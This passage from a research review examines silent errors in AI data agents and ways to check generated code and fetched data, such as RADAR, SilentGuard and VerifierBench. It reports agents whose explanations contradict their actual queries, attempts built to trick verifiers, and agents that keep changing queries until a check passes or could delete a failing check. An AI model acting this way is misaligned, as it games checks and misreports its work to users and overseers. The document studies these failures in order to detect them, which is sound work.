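The 38.4% figure may understate DS-STAR's silent errors, because Yan and colleagues looked only at runs that scored zero. KramaBench gives partial credit, so a run can contain an error that the agent didn't mention and still score above zero. But the figure may overstate how common silent errors are in everyday use, because the tasks were hard. In DABStep, a benchmark of questions on financial data, 378 of the 450 tasks are classed as difficult. DS-STAR got 22.8% of those right and 86.1% of the easy ones, so a user with simpler questions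 would see fewer errors, including silent ones.

The audit is also meant to make the case for RADAR, a system that the same researchers built to catch such errors. But DS-STAR was a relatively strong agent to audit. Silent errors and missing results together affected 46.4% of its tasks, the lowest rate among the six existing agents that Yan and colleagues tested. The highest was 83.0%.

### Right answers from the wrong query

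An audit of failed runs can't find mistakes in runs that succeeded. Suppose someone asks for the hour of peak demand last year, excluding hours that the grid operator marked as estimates. If the peak hour wasn't an estimate, a query that doesn't exclude estimates still gives the right answer, but the same query may give a wrong answer for the next year.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tried to measure how often this happens. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark in which the model writes database queries in the language SQL. For each question, the benchmark has a reference query. Their method has four steps:

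1. Run the model's query and the reference query on the same database, and count the answer as correct if the results match.
2. Reduce the reference query to a list of operations, including its joins, filters, groupings and sums.
3. Compare the model's query with that list and fail it for any serious mismatch, such as a missing filter or a wrong join.
4. Check that the final answer follows from the query that ran and, where the model had described its plan in advance, that the query matches the plan.

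One of the three prompts asked the model for the query straight away, another asked for a short summary of the intended operations first, and the third asked for a structured plan, or "contract", listing the tables, filters and calculations.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct, but the query failed the check | Wrong answers | Wrong, but the query passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 80 | 30 |
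| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 78 | 34 |
| Contract first | 24 | 11 | 76 | 27 |

Roughly half of the correct answers came from a query that failed the check. Dutta and Moharir caution that, with so few correct answers, the true share for the first prompt could be anywhere from 31.5% to 76.9%, and the data can't show which prompt is best. Their checker also fails some valid queries because it can't always detect that two differently written SQL queries are equivalent.

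The last column gives a bigger reason for doubt, because passing the check was hardly any evidence that an answer was correct. Across the three prompts, 31 of the 122 queries that passed (25%) gave the right answer, compared with 35 of the 178 that failed (20%). Perhaps the checker misses errors inside an operation, such as a filter that is present but has the wrong value, or step 1 rejects good results over small differences in the output. Either way, the study supports the claim that an agent can be right by accident but gives no usable estimate of how often this happens.

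The comparison with the model's own description is more directly useful to someone reading an agent's answer. With the summary prompt, 83 queries ran, but the summary, query and answer were consistent in only 67 of those runs. An agent might say that it excluded estimated hours when its query included them, and a user who checked the explanation instead of the code would be wrongly reassured.

### From answer accuracy to a tool's error rate

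None of the accuracy figures above can be converted into an error rate for the tool that fetched the data. As in the earlier calculation for faults, the share of wrong answers depends on how often the tool returns bad data, and on how often the agent goes wrong with bad data and with good data. A benchmark that marks only the final answer measures none of these three rates. An agent with 75 correct answers out of 100, about what GPT-5.2 scored on the EnergyEvals data tasks, could have a faultless tool or a terrible one (the splits here are made up):

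| Good data, right answer | Good data, wrong answer | Bad data, right answer | Bad data, wrong answer | Retrieval error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 55 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 45% |

The third column is plausible because bad data still leads to a right answer when the error falls within the tolerance, the missing rows don't matter to the question, or the agent notices the problem and fetches the data another way.

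A low error rate per tool call can still lead to a high error rate per answer. GPT-5.2 made an average of 9.8 tool calls per data task. If an answer depended on ten calls, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, and nothing else could go wrong, an error rate of 2.8% per call would reduce accuracy to 75%. This isn't an estimate for GPT-5.2, because real calls aren't independent and agents recover from some errors.

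To measure the retrieval error rate, researchers would have to grade the retrieved data separately from the answer. For every call, they would need a record of the request as the function sent it, including the dataset, filters, dates and frequency, and the raw reply, including the row count, units and any warnings. They would also need a reference copy of the rows that should have come back. For a saved tool, the record should also include the source code, so that researchers can run the tool on inputs that no task used.

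Parts of this already exist. EnergyEvals stores every tool call with its arguments and the raw response, so an expert could grade the retrievals later, though Akinpelu and colleagues have published these traces for only 30 of the questions. In CivicBench, Wu and colleagues score an answer's source, coverage and scope as well as its number. They also give credit for a refusal, instead of counting it as an error, if the agent identifies what is missing and offers the most detailed alternative the data supports.

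Necula's scoring comes closest, since it marks the dataset, filters, values and unit separately. With live official data, the agency may revise a figure after the researchers have saved the reference copy, and the revision would then count as a mistake by the agent. To check for this, Necula compared the data that Eurostat returned during the experiment with the saved copy for all 30 tasks, and they matched.

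## Trials of ways to check generated code and fetched data

Researchers can grade a retrieval against a saved copy of the correct rows, but someone who asks an agent for a new figure has no such copy, so a check has to find errors without knowing the answer. The simplest method lets the model test its own work. Methods that rely less on the model compare its code with a separately written program, make it declare each operation for ordinary software to inspect, or have the harness test the data service and hold back any number that fails.

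### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes a function can also write the test for it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. An agent received the instructions for a task but, instead of doing the task, had to write a verifier, a program that examines an attempt and returns "pass" or "fail". The 222 tasks came from six existing benchmarks and involved calling the right functions, changing the state of a simulated service such as a bank, or fixing software.

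Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts. Of these, 1,566 were valid, and many of them solved the task in an unusual but permitted way. The other 3,427 were invalid, including 798 that tried to trick the verifier. The score is the percentage of valid attempts accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A verifier that gives every attempt the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. These are six of the 19 models:

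| Model | Valid attempts accepted (%) | Invalid attempts rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4 | 83.3 | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones, but some verifiers rejected everything. False rejections may be safer than false acceptances in a data-fetching tool because they are easier to notice, but a verifier that rejects everything is useless. In a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers in each run rejected every attempt, valid or not. If 70 of the 222 verifiers behind the table's top row, about a third, did the same, the other 152 were fairly good, accepting about 98% of valid attempts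 and rejecting about 92% of invalid ones.

One correct example is enough to detect a verifier that rejects everything. For a function that fetches an agency's official data, the example could be a figure the agency has already published, such as an annual total from a report.

To find out why the agents hadn't noticed the faults, Yin and colleagues read 16 of the faulty verifiers and the agents' records of writing them. In eight cases, the agent had tried the verifier only on attempts that the verifier's mistaken rule happened to allow. In the other eight, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting a valid attempt to pass. One verifier for a shopping task identified office items with a list of keywords that left out headphones, so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine valid attempts.

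Another verifier treated an omitted setting as empty, although the documentation gave a default value. The agent's tests always filled in the setting, so they never checked what happened when it was omitted. A test for a function that uses EIA's data could miss a wrong default frequency in the same way.

Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped. Its score rose by 0.5 in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. People make mistakes in verifiers too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the source benchmarks had defects. In 35 of those tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

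The agent also has to decide whether to write the test before or after the function. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected programs that ran normally but returned some wrong outputs, much as a data tool does when it fails silently. Five models wrote tests for these programs. The tests counted as finding a fault if one failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one.

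Tests written from the task description alone found about 25% of the faults. When the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own earlier work, the tests found about 14%. Once a model could see the code, also giving it the description added only 1.9 percentage points. The models had apparently taken their idea of the right answer from the code. For example, if an agent's function adds up all six of EIA's sector codes and so counts all sales twice, an agent that writes a test by reading the function may well use the doubled total as the expected result.

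The tests written from descriptions ran more than 95% of the programs' lines on average but missed three quarters of the faults. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it expects the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues chose the hardest fault available for each task, so such tests may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

Results from other studies vary widely. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only 2.98% of tests written from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the repaired version. This figure counts individual tests, so it should be lower than the share of faults that a whole set of tests finds. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), sets of model-written tests found at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had inputs that trigger the fault and a description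 of the correct behaviour.

By contrast, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the models because they had extra context from the project and the study focused on testing at the time of a bug fix, while the human tests were general ones that had presumably already missed these bugs. The result also suggests that context makes a large difference.

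Data-fetching tools are also hard to test because the tests need real input values. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a design presented at the AAAI conference on AI, points out that many functions need values found only in the running service, such as a valid account number. A model that makes up such a value gets an empty reply. With EIA's data, an invented region code would produce the same empty reply whether the function was correct or broken.

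ToolSmith writes each test with a gap for a real value. It then finds a request in the API's documentation that returns real values, runs it and fills the gap. An agent tries the new function on the finished test, and the system compares the reply with the API's declared format and the values in the test. If they don't match, a model diagnoses the problem and rewrites the function.

A function that only reads data gets no further checks. A reply with only 5,000 of the year's 8,760 hours would pass, because it has the right format and region. Vakudavathu and colleagues report no benchmark results, so how many errors the design catches is unknown.

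### A second program for the same job

Instead of testing a function, a user can have another agent write one from the same description and compare the results. If each function is wrong on 5% of requests and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%, so comparing their results exposes nearly every error.

However, the mistakes may not be independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The program decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron and colleagues used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. They ran the 48 resulting programs that passed an entry test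 of 200 cases on a million random inputs.

If version *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of the inputs, and the failures are independent, the share of inputs on which at least two versions fail is:

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) − ∑ᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

The formula calculates the chance that at least two versions fail on the same input by subtracting from 1 the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does. It predicted about 115 such inputs in the million, but the actual number was 429.

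Twenty-seven of the versions never failed. Most of the others made the same geometry mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents often did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both versions failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

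Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three versions vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. But one version failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-version average is about 173. Voting mainly removes errors that one version makes alone, because two versions that share a mistake outvote a correct third. For fetched data, it is therefore safer to report any disagreement than to take the majority answer.

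Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong option, especially if both were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

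Two agents' functions that return the same average demand are better evidence of a correct answer than two models that pick the same multiple-choice option, because a number can be wrong in far more ways. The exception is when both agents take a mistake from a common source, such as the inconsistent price units in EIA's manual. Programs can also share mistakes even if they look different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that measures of how differently programs are written don't reveal whether they fail on different inputs.

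The larger problem for data-fetching tools is that both functions call the same service. If ten agents rewrote the draft function for Texas without fetching further pages, all ten could receive the same 5,000 rows and agree exactly. Ron and colleagues tested only faults in the programs themselves.

Fetching the figure from a different publisher, such as the grid operator instead of EIA, would avoid this. But the publishers may define the figure differently, as with Austria's load, so someone has to read the definitions when the two values disagree.

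### Data operators with declared inputs

Ordinary software can't easily determine what a free-form script is meant to do. It can inspect a step more easily if the agent has to state which tables the step uses and what it does with them. Yan and colleagues built RADAR on this principle to catch the kinds of silent error they found when auditing the DS-STAR agent.

RADAR has eight data operators. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe lists the values in a column, and Query runs an SQL query. When the agent submits a Query, it has to name the input tables and the output table. RADAR records the columns and row counts of every table so far, along with anything Probe found, and compares each new query with these records before running it.

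One of RADAR's rules rejects a query that filters for a value missing from the column, but only if Probe has already listed every value in that column. Suppose the agent filters a country column for "United States", and a preview of the table contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" may occur further down. Probe's list counts as complete if it has no repeats and its length equals the database's count of distinct values, as long as that count is within RADAR's limit. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the list so that the agent can correct the filter.

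If the agent had loaded the full table, this rule would catch the sector code CO from EIA's manual, because the table uses COM. It wouldn't help with "Pumped Storage" and "Pumped storage", because both spellings exist in the data and a filter for either one passes. A list also covers only the data that the agent loaded, so it may be incomplete if the service cut the table short.

RADAR also checks joins before a query runs. If a query combines two tables that each have several rows and doesn't specify how the rows match, RADAR rejects it. The agent then has to add a matching condition or explicitly request every combination. For example, if an agent combined 8,760 hours of demand with 12 monthly fuel prices and forgot to match the months, the result would have 105,120 rows, and a sum of the demand column would be 12 times too large.

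A join can also lose rows despite a proper matching condition, for instance because one table lacks a year. RADAR has no rule against this, since the agent sometimes intends to lose rows. It records the output of each step, but the agent has to notice the missing rows. If a filter or join produces no rows at all, RADAR returns a diagnosis with the empty result.

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR and DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks with the same model:

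| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a silent error | 405 | 289 |
| Runs with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, % of delivered results | 41.8 | 28.1 |
| Wrong scope or selection, % of delivered results | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Wrong transformation, % of delivered results | 12.4 | 3.7 |

Silent errors fell by 28.6%. Converted into runs, wrong transformations fell from about 120 to 38, roughly 70% of the total reduction. Wrong scope or selection, the most common error in both systems, fell only from about 171 runs to 161. A program can detect that a join has no matching condition, but not that the agent chose the whole state when the user wanted the main Texas grid.

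The rules also don't explain the full difference between the two systems. RADAR has a better way of searching files, and when Yan and colleagues removed it, silent errors rose from 289 to 409. Removing the checks, along with the feedback and repairs that come with them, raised silent errors to 377. By this measure, the checks prevented 88 silent errors, about a quarter of those that would otherwise have occurred.

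Declared operators don't make an agent more accurate by themselves. He, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlow-Harness*, had Claude Opus 4.7 build data pipelines from the operators of the DataFlow system. Their software rejects a change if the steps form a loop or if one step's output doesn't fit the next step's input. He and colleagues state that these checks establish a valid structure, not a correct meaning. They ran 12 tasks ten times each:

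| What the agent produced | Runs that met the task's criteria (%) |
|---|---|
| A free-form script | 91.7 |
| A free-form script, with DataFlow's code to consult | 94.2 |
| A pipeline of operators | 83.3 |
| A pipeline of operators, with written guidance | 93.3 |

The agent did worst when it had the operators but no guidance on combining them. With guidance, it matched the scripts and cost 43% less than the better script arrangement. The pipelines are easier for people to inspect and edit, but the structural checks did not visibly improve correctness on these tasks.

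### A harness that tests the data service

When a service ignores a filter, its reply can still be consistent, so neither a model nor a program will find the error by studying the reply. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public services and found this behaviour in 10. To detect it, their system, SilentGuard, has the harness send extra requests to the service.

Its main check is an identity for counts. Take all the records that meet some set of conditions *F*, and add one more condition *C*. Every record in the set either meets *C* or doesn't, so, writing *N* for the count that a correct service returns:

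*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*)

Suppose a catalogue has 250 records and 120 of them meet the condition. A correct service returns 120 records for the condition and 130 for its negation, which add up to 250. If the service ignores the filter, it returns all 250 records both times, for a total of 500. The harness can detect this error without knowing that the right answer is 120.

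The same catalogue also shows where the identity misleads. In these constructed cases, the total is always 250 and the right answer is always 120:

| What happens | Condition | Negation | Sum | Check | Is the count right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service works | 120 | 130 | 250 | Passes | Yes |
| It ignores the filter | 250 | 250 | 500 | Fails | No |
| It ignores the word "not" | 120 | 120 | 240 | Fails | Yes |
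| 20 records are blank in this field, and neither request counts them | 120 | 110 | 230 | Fails | Yes |
| The filter also matches 30 records with a similar name | 150 | 100 | 250 | Passes | No |

When there are several conditions, the harness repeats the check for each one. Each condition takes two extra requests, for a maximum of six in the experiments. If a count fails, the harness sends the original request again and repeats the check. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent that the count couldn't be verified. It also rejects a final answer whose count hasn't passed the check. After two rejections, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

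Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only a count. They ran the questions without a fault and with six kinds of persistent fault, such as an ignored filter, a capped total or a count that was too high by one. These are the averages for seven open-weight models:

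| What the harness did | Wrong, with a fault (%) | Correct, with a fault (%) | "Cannot be determined", with a fault (%) | Correct, without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Added a warning to a failed count | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Added a warning and permitted the agent to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withheld a failed count | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

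The warning helped very little, although the agents noticed it. In an earlier version of this test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. Those answers gave the user some sign of a problem, but the number was still wrong.

Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers, but only when combined with the check. When the prompt gave this permission without any evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong. With both the warning and the permission, one model gave no wrong answers, while another was wrong 59% of the time. When the harness withheld the number, no model was wrong more than 4% of the time.

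Dip and colleagues had another model judge each count, to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the power to block. When the judge could block a count, 70.8% of answers were wrong if it saw only the request and the reply, and 6.1% were wrong if it also saw the results of the extra requests. When it saw those results but could only advise, 71.2% were wrong.

Removing the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness refused unverified answers but left that count visible. The rate of wrong answers then ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% depending on the model, often because the agent kept changing its query until another count passed the check.

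Among the three GPT-5.6 models, a warning reduced Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% but left Terra's at 53.9% and Luna's at 63.2%. When counts were withheld, all three gave wrong answers at most 1.4% of the time. When the models had to run the check themselves, their wrong answers averaged 4.5%, but the share of fault-free questions they answered correctly fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

### What SilentGuard costs, and where it does worse

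SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, the agents would answer 90% of tasks without SilentGuard, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With it, they would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong figure does. It probably is for a number in a published report, but it may not be for a rough estimate.

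Some of the withheld numbers were correct. The share of correct answers under a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, probably mostly because of the fault in which the service ignores the word "not". That fault breaks the harness's own test request but doesn't affect the user's count.

A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2, and the model processed almost three times as much text. The extra queries could be a problem on a service with a tight request limit. The identity also depends on the data not changing while the harness sends the queries. It held on all 25 live queries Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample, and figures such as hourly demand change constantly.

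The 1.7% applies to faults that the check can mostly detect. After finishing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong counts came from faults that keep the identity true, such as a text search that also matches related words. The full check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts from a simulated service that adjusted all its replies to satisfy the identity.

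They also let the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. This recovered the right number in 57.3% of runs with the original faults. With the new faults, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong, but the harness marked them as verified and released them.

On nine real services, the agents worked from documentation that gave one filter a wrong name, which the service ignores. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from a much simpler check, which rejects any setting that isn't on the service's published list and left 21.0% of answers wrong when used alone. With this check, the agent gets an error when it uses the wrong name and can then look for the right one.

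With SilentGuard, no answers from iNaturalist or ChEMBL were wrong, but 57% of answers from the NCBI gene database were. NCBI's filters are part of the search text, so a list of permitted settings doesn't help.

Checking names against a list also doesn't catch a wrong value given with a correct name. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with the list check alone. Another check is to repeat the request with a different value and compare the counts. If the count doesn't change, the service has probably ignored the filter. This check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct and the rest were abstentions.

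### How the idea could apply to energy data

Nobody has tested SilentGuard on energy data, so what follows is an illustration. Official statistics have many relations that correct data must satisfy. The simplest is the number of hours in a period, which is 8,760 for an ordinary year. A harness could compare the timestamps in a reply with a list of the hours that should be there:

```python
expected = all_hours(start, end)      # 8,760 for an ordinary year
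received = sorted(r["period"] for r in rows)
if received != expected:
    raise ValueError("hours missing, repeated or out of range")
```

Here `all_hours` stands for a small function that lists every hour in the period, in the same format and time zone as the reply. The check would stop the draft function for Texas when it received only 5,000 rows. It would also catch pages that repeat some hours and skip others, which a plain row count can miss. The monitor in RetryRealistic had no such outside information.

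The list of expected hours has to allow for clock changes. With an ENTSO-E file of type A03, the harness has to fill in the repeated values before it compares the hours. It also needs a separate check for blank values and false zeros, because a row with the right timestamp can still contain either one.

Another test checks whether parts add up to their total. In EIA's retail data, the five sectors should add up, apart from rounding, to the sixth code, which is the total. If the sectors add up to 400 and the function returns 800, it has probably included the total in its sum.

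Regional demand should likewise add up to national demand. Suppose three regions use 300, 150 and 50 gigawatt-hours, and the national figure is 500. A function that misses the smallest region gets 450, a 10% gap that is easy to see. But EIA adjusts its national totals and publishes some regional figures as it receives them, so the two may not match even when the function is correct. If the check allows a 3% difference, any region that uses less than 3% of the country's electricity could be missing without the check detecting it.

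An error that affects both sides equally also passes the check. If a function reads every value in the wrong unit or shifts every series by an hour, the regions still add up to the national total.

SilentGuard withholds a number only if it fails an exact check, and gives a warning if the check might be wrong. By that rule, a missing hour would block the answer, and a small gap between the regions and the national total would produce a warning. The experiments suggest that such a warning needs to come with explicit permission for the model to abstain, and that some models may ignore the warning even then. The exact checks should run in the harness instead of the generated tool, because an agent trying to make its function work can delete a check that keeps failing.

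### What each check can and cannot detect

The entries for hours and totals follow from the examples above, not from trials.

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent writes | Crashes, and wrong results where the agent knows what to expect | A misunderstanding that the function and the test share |
| Tests with real values from the API | Functions that fail or return the wrong format for inputs that exist | Incomplete data in the right format |
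| A second program, same service | Mistakes that only one program makes | Shared misreadings of the manual, and errors in the service's replies |
| A second publisher | Errors in one publisher's data or in the code that reads it | Which figure is right, if the definitions differ |
| Declared data operators (RADAR) | Filter values absent from a fully listed column, and joins with no matching condition | A valid filter for the wrong thing, and rows that never arrived |
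| The service's list of settings | Misnamed filters | Wrong values, and filters inside search text |
| A changed filter value | Filters that the service ignores | Filters that work but select the wrong records |
| The count identity (SilentGuard) | Ignored filters, capped totals and counts that are off by one | Faults that keep the sum true, and conditions that the agent never sent |
| The expected hours | Truncated replies, and missing or repeated hours | False zeros, wrong units and the wrong region |
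| Parts against a total | Missing parts and double counting | Errors that affect both sides equally, and gaps within the tolerance |

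## Case reports from automated research and systems in daily use

Case reports can describe only the errors that somebody found, whereas researchers testing a checking method usually know which results are wrong. A case report can therefore show that a failure happens outside a test and how it was discovered, but not how often it happens. If a tool's users notice ten wrong figures among 1,000, the error rate is at least 1%, but it could be 20%, because they may have missed wrong figures that looked right.

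### Ten errors in a study of the Texas grid

In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) had two agents simulate faults on a synthetic version of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The simulations tested whether a large battery and a data centre beside it would stay connected through the faults, and whether generators elsewhere would fall out of step. One agent simulated the whole grid, and the other simulated the area around the battery in much finer detail. Both ran on Grok 4.7, with instructions to set the pass criteria in advance, log every attempt and stop when blocked.

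The work took 3.8 days and at least 63 messages from the authors, 38 of which were check-ins. Afterwards, the authors went through the logs and reports and listed ten errors:

| How the error came to light | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own check | 2 | An exported file had two quantities swapped |
| An agent's own report | 1 | One simulator's model of the lightly loaded grid stayed invalid after three attempts |
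| A review of a draft report | 1 | The simulated voltage jumped to 2.39 times normal after a fault cleared |
| The authors' oversight | 6 | An agent took a real runaway for a numerical glitch |

The swapped export is the closest of the ten to a data-fetching error. The agent with the full grid had to send the other agent a description of part of the network. The description included conductance (G), which determines how much real power a component uses, and susceptance (B), which determines how much reactive power it supplies or absorbs. Reactive power does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. Both quantities are plain decimals in the same unit, so a program can load the file without an error even if they are swapped.

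A hypothetical component has G = 0 and B = 0.5, where 1 stands for 100 megawatts of real power or 100 megavars of reactive power. At normal voltage, it supplies 50 megavars and uses no real power. Swapping the values makes it a 50-megawatt load.

The second agent found the swap by comparing the export with its own model of the network. Kemabonta and colleagues list the correction as 7.193 megavars, which would presumably have been hard to notice in the final results. This check follows the same principle as writing a second program for the same job, and it leaves the same difficulty. Even after the correction, the two models' voltages differed by up to 4.8% of the normal level on the lightly loaded grid, and somebody had to judge whether that was an error too.

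The list of ten may be incomplete. In one group of detailed simulations, the battery supplied 130 megawatts, although the specification had it charging at 133. The paper mentions this but doesn't count it as an error. It may have been deliberate, but a wrong sign would look the same. The number of errors the authors caught, six, also depends on how closely they looked, so the list doesn't show that agents catch 20% of their own mistakes.

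### A rejected depth and an accepted decade

Agents can correct a request much more easily when the service returns an error. *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes PANGAEA-GPT, a team of agents that searches and analyses data from an earth-science archive. In one task, an agent needed ocean currents for a map of microplastics near Antarctica and requested surface currents from the Copernicus Marine Service. The service rejected the request because the shallowest layer in its ocean model is at a depth of 0.494 metres. The agent read the error, found the nearest valid depth and tried again successfully.

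EIA's API, by contrast, returns no error for an unknown sector code. Choosing the nearest valid value is also safe only for some settings. A half-metre difference in depth hardly matters on a map of surface currents, but a function that replaced an unknown region code with the most similar valid one could fetch another region's demand data.

In another task, the agent noticed that 83 of 2,013 positions along a ship's route had no valid temperature, because the route touched the edge of the area it had downloaded. It widened the area by about 0.3 degrees and fetched the data again. Here, too, the agent had a clue in the visibly invalid values.

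The same system failed silently when there was no such clue. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents from four systems that their group had built. When someone asked PANGAEA-GPT for 2019 measurements from Argo floats, which drift through the ocean recording temperature and salinity, it returned good Argo data from 2006. A search for underwater sound recordings from the Pacific returned 28 datasets, 26 of them from the Weddell Sea off Antarctica. The results looked plausible because the instruments and variables were right, and only an evaluation of the system exposed the errors.

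Several other incidents came from faults in retrieval code that could easily occur in a generated tool:

- One tool checked the start date of a request but not the end date. When a request ran into the future, the tool returned the data that existed and reported full coverage. It also stored the short file under the full date range, so later requests would get the same gap.
- Another tool stored downloads under the variable, years and area, but not the months. It later used a June–August file to answer a request for the whole year, and the file became the baseline for a comparison of climate models.
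- A third passed longitudes between −180 and 180 to a grid numbered from 0 to 360. For about fourteen months, it gave temperatures from the wrong continent for every place in the Western Hemisphere.

Houston's longitude is about −95, which is 265 on the grid's 0-to-360 scale. Searching that grid for the column nearest to −95 gives longitude 0, so the tool would have looked up a point at Houston's latitude in the Algerian Sahara.

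A comparison with the expected dates would have caught the first two faults. Reading the answers didn't reliably catch faults of this kind. In one of the systems, a query swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years. When the query returned a deep-sea fish for a question about an inland garden, the model explained the fish as a sign of nearby marine systems.

Tools that experts have tested can prevent some of these errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment with seven hydrology tasks in which agents solved about 5% on the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they had to use a catalogue of validated tools. In one failure, the agent's script found the information needed to weight an average properly but didn't use it. The grading required results bit-for-bit identical to an expert's, so the 5% probably excludes some usable answers. The experiment also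 supplied the data, so it tested analysis more than fetching.

### Forty accepted plans from prepared data

People can also prepare the data themselves. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, prepared the regional data on demand, power plants, transmission and weather before the agents started. The agents then decided which technologies a plan could use, how much of each it could build, how batteries would operate and whether to upgrade local lines. For each proposal, one program worked out the cheapest investments and a year of hourly operation, and another checked the effect on typical local networks. A plan had to pass the physical checks and stay within a carbon limit that the agents couldn't change.

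The main experiment covered ten combinations of region and year, including New York in 2035 and Brazil in 2030. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked on all ten, once as a single agent and once as a team. All forty searches ended with an accepted plan.

This result is less demanding than it sounds. The software kept the cheapest plan that had passed at any point in a search, so the agent's last proposal didn't need to pass. The optimization program also enforced the carbon limit itself. In three of the ten scenarios, all four arrangements reached the same cost to the nearest thousand dollars, so the program probably determined much of the outcome.

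The checks did catch bad plans. In an earlier set of searches with a looser carbon limit, a team of agents removed a line upgrade from a plan for Texas, which made the plan 0.22% cheaper but caused three hours of low voltage. The software rejected the change, and the agents restored the upgrade in the next round.

The agents get no such feedback about bad input data. If someone had prepared a file with an average demand of 45 gigawatts when the true figure was 50, the agents would have planned too small a system, and the checks would have compared the plan with the same wrong file. The forty accepted plans are therefore evidence only of how well the agents plan, since their data fetching was not tested.

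Lee and colleagues describe preparing data and interpreting sources as essential expert work. It involved choices like those that a generated tool can get wrong. For Australia, which was in a wider set of searches, they averaged five-minute demand readings to get hourly ones. Adding the readings up would have made demand twelve times too high. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the input files, which lets others confirm that the files haven't changed since, but not that the data in them was correct.

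### How an error message became a news story

A system in daily use can repeat the same mistake for months, whereas test projects last only days. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as preparing an evening digest, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. It has 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other checks.

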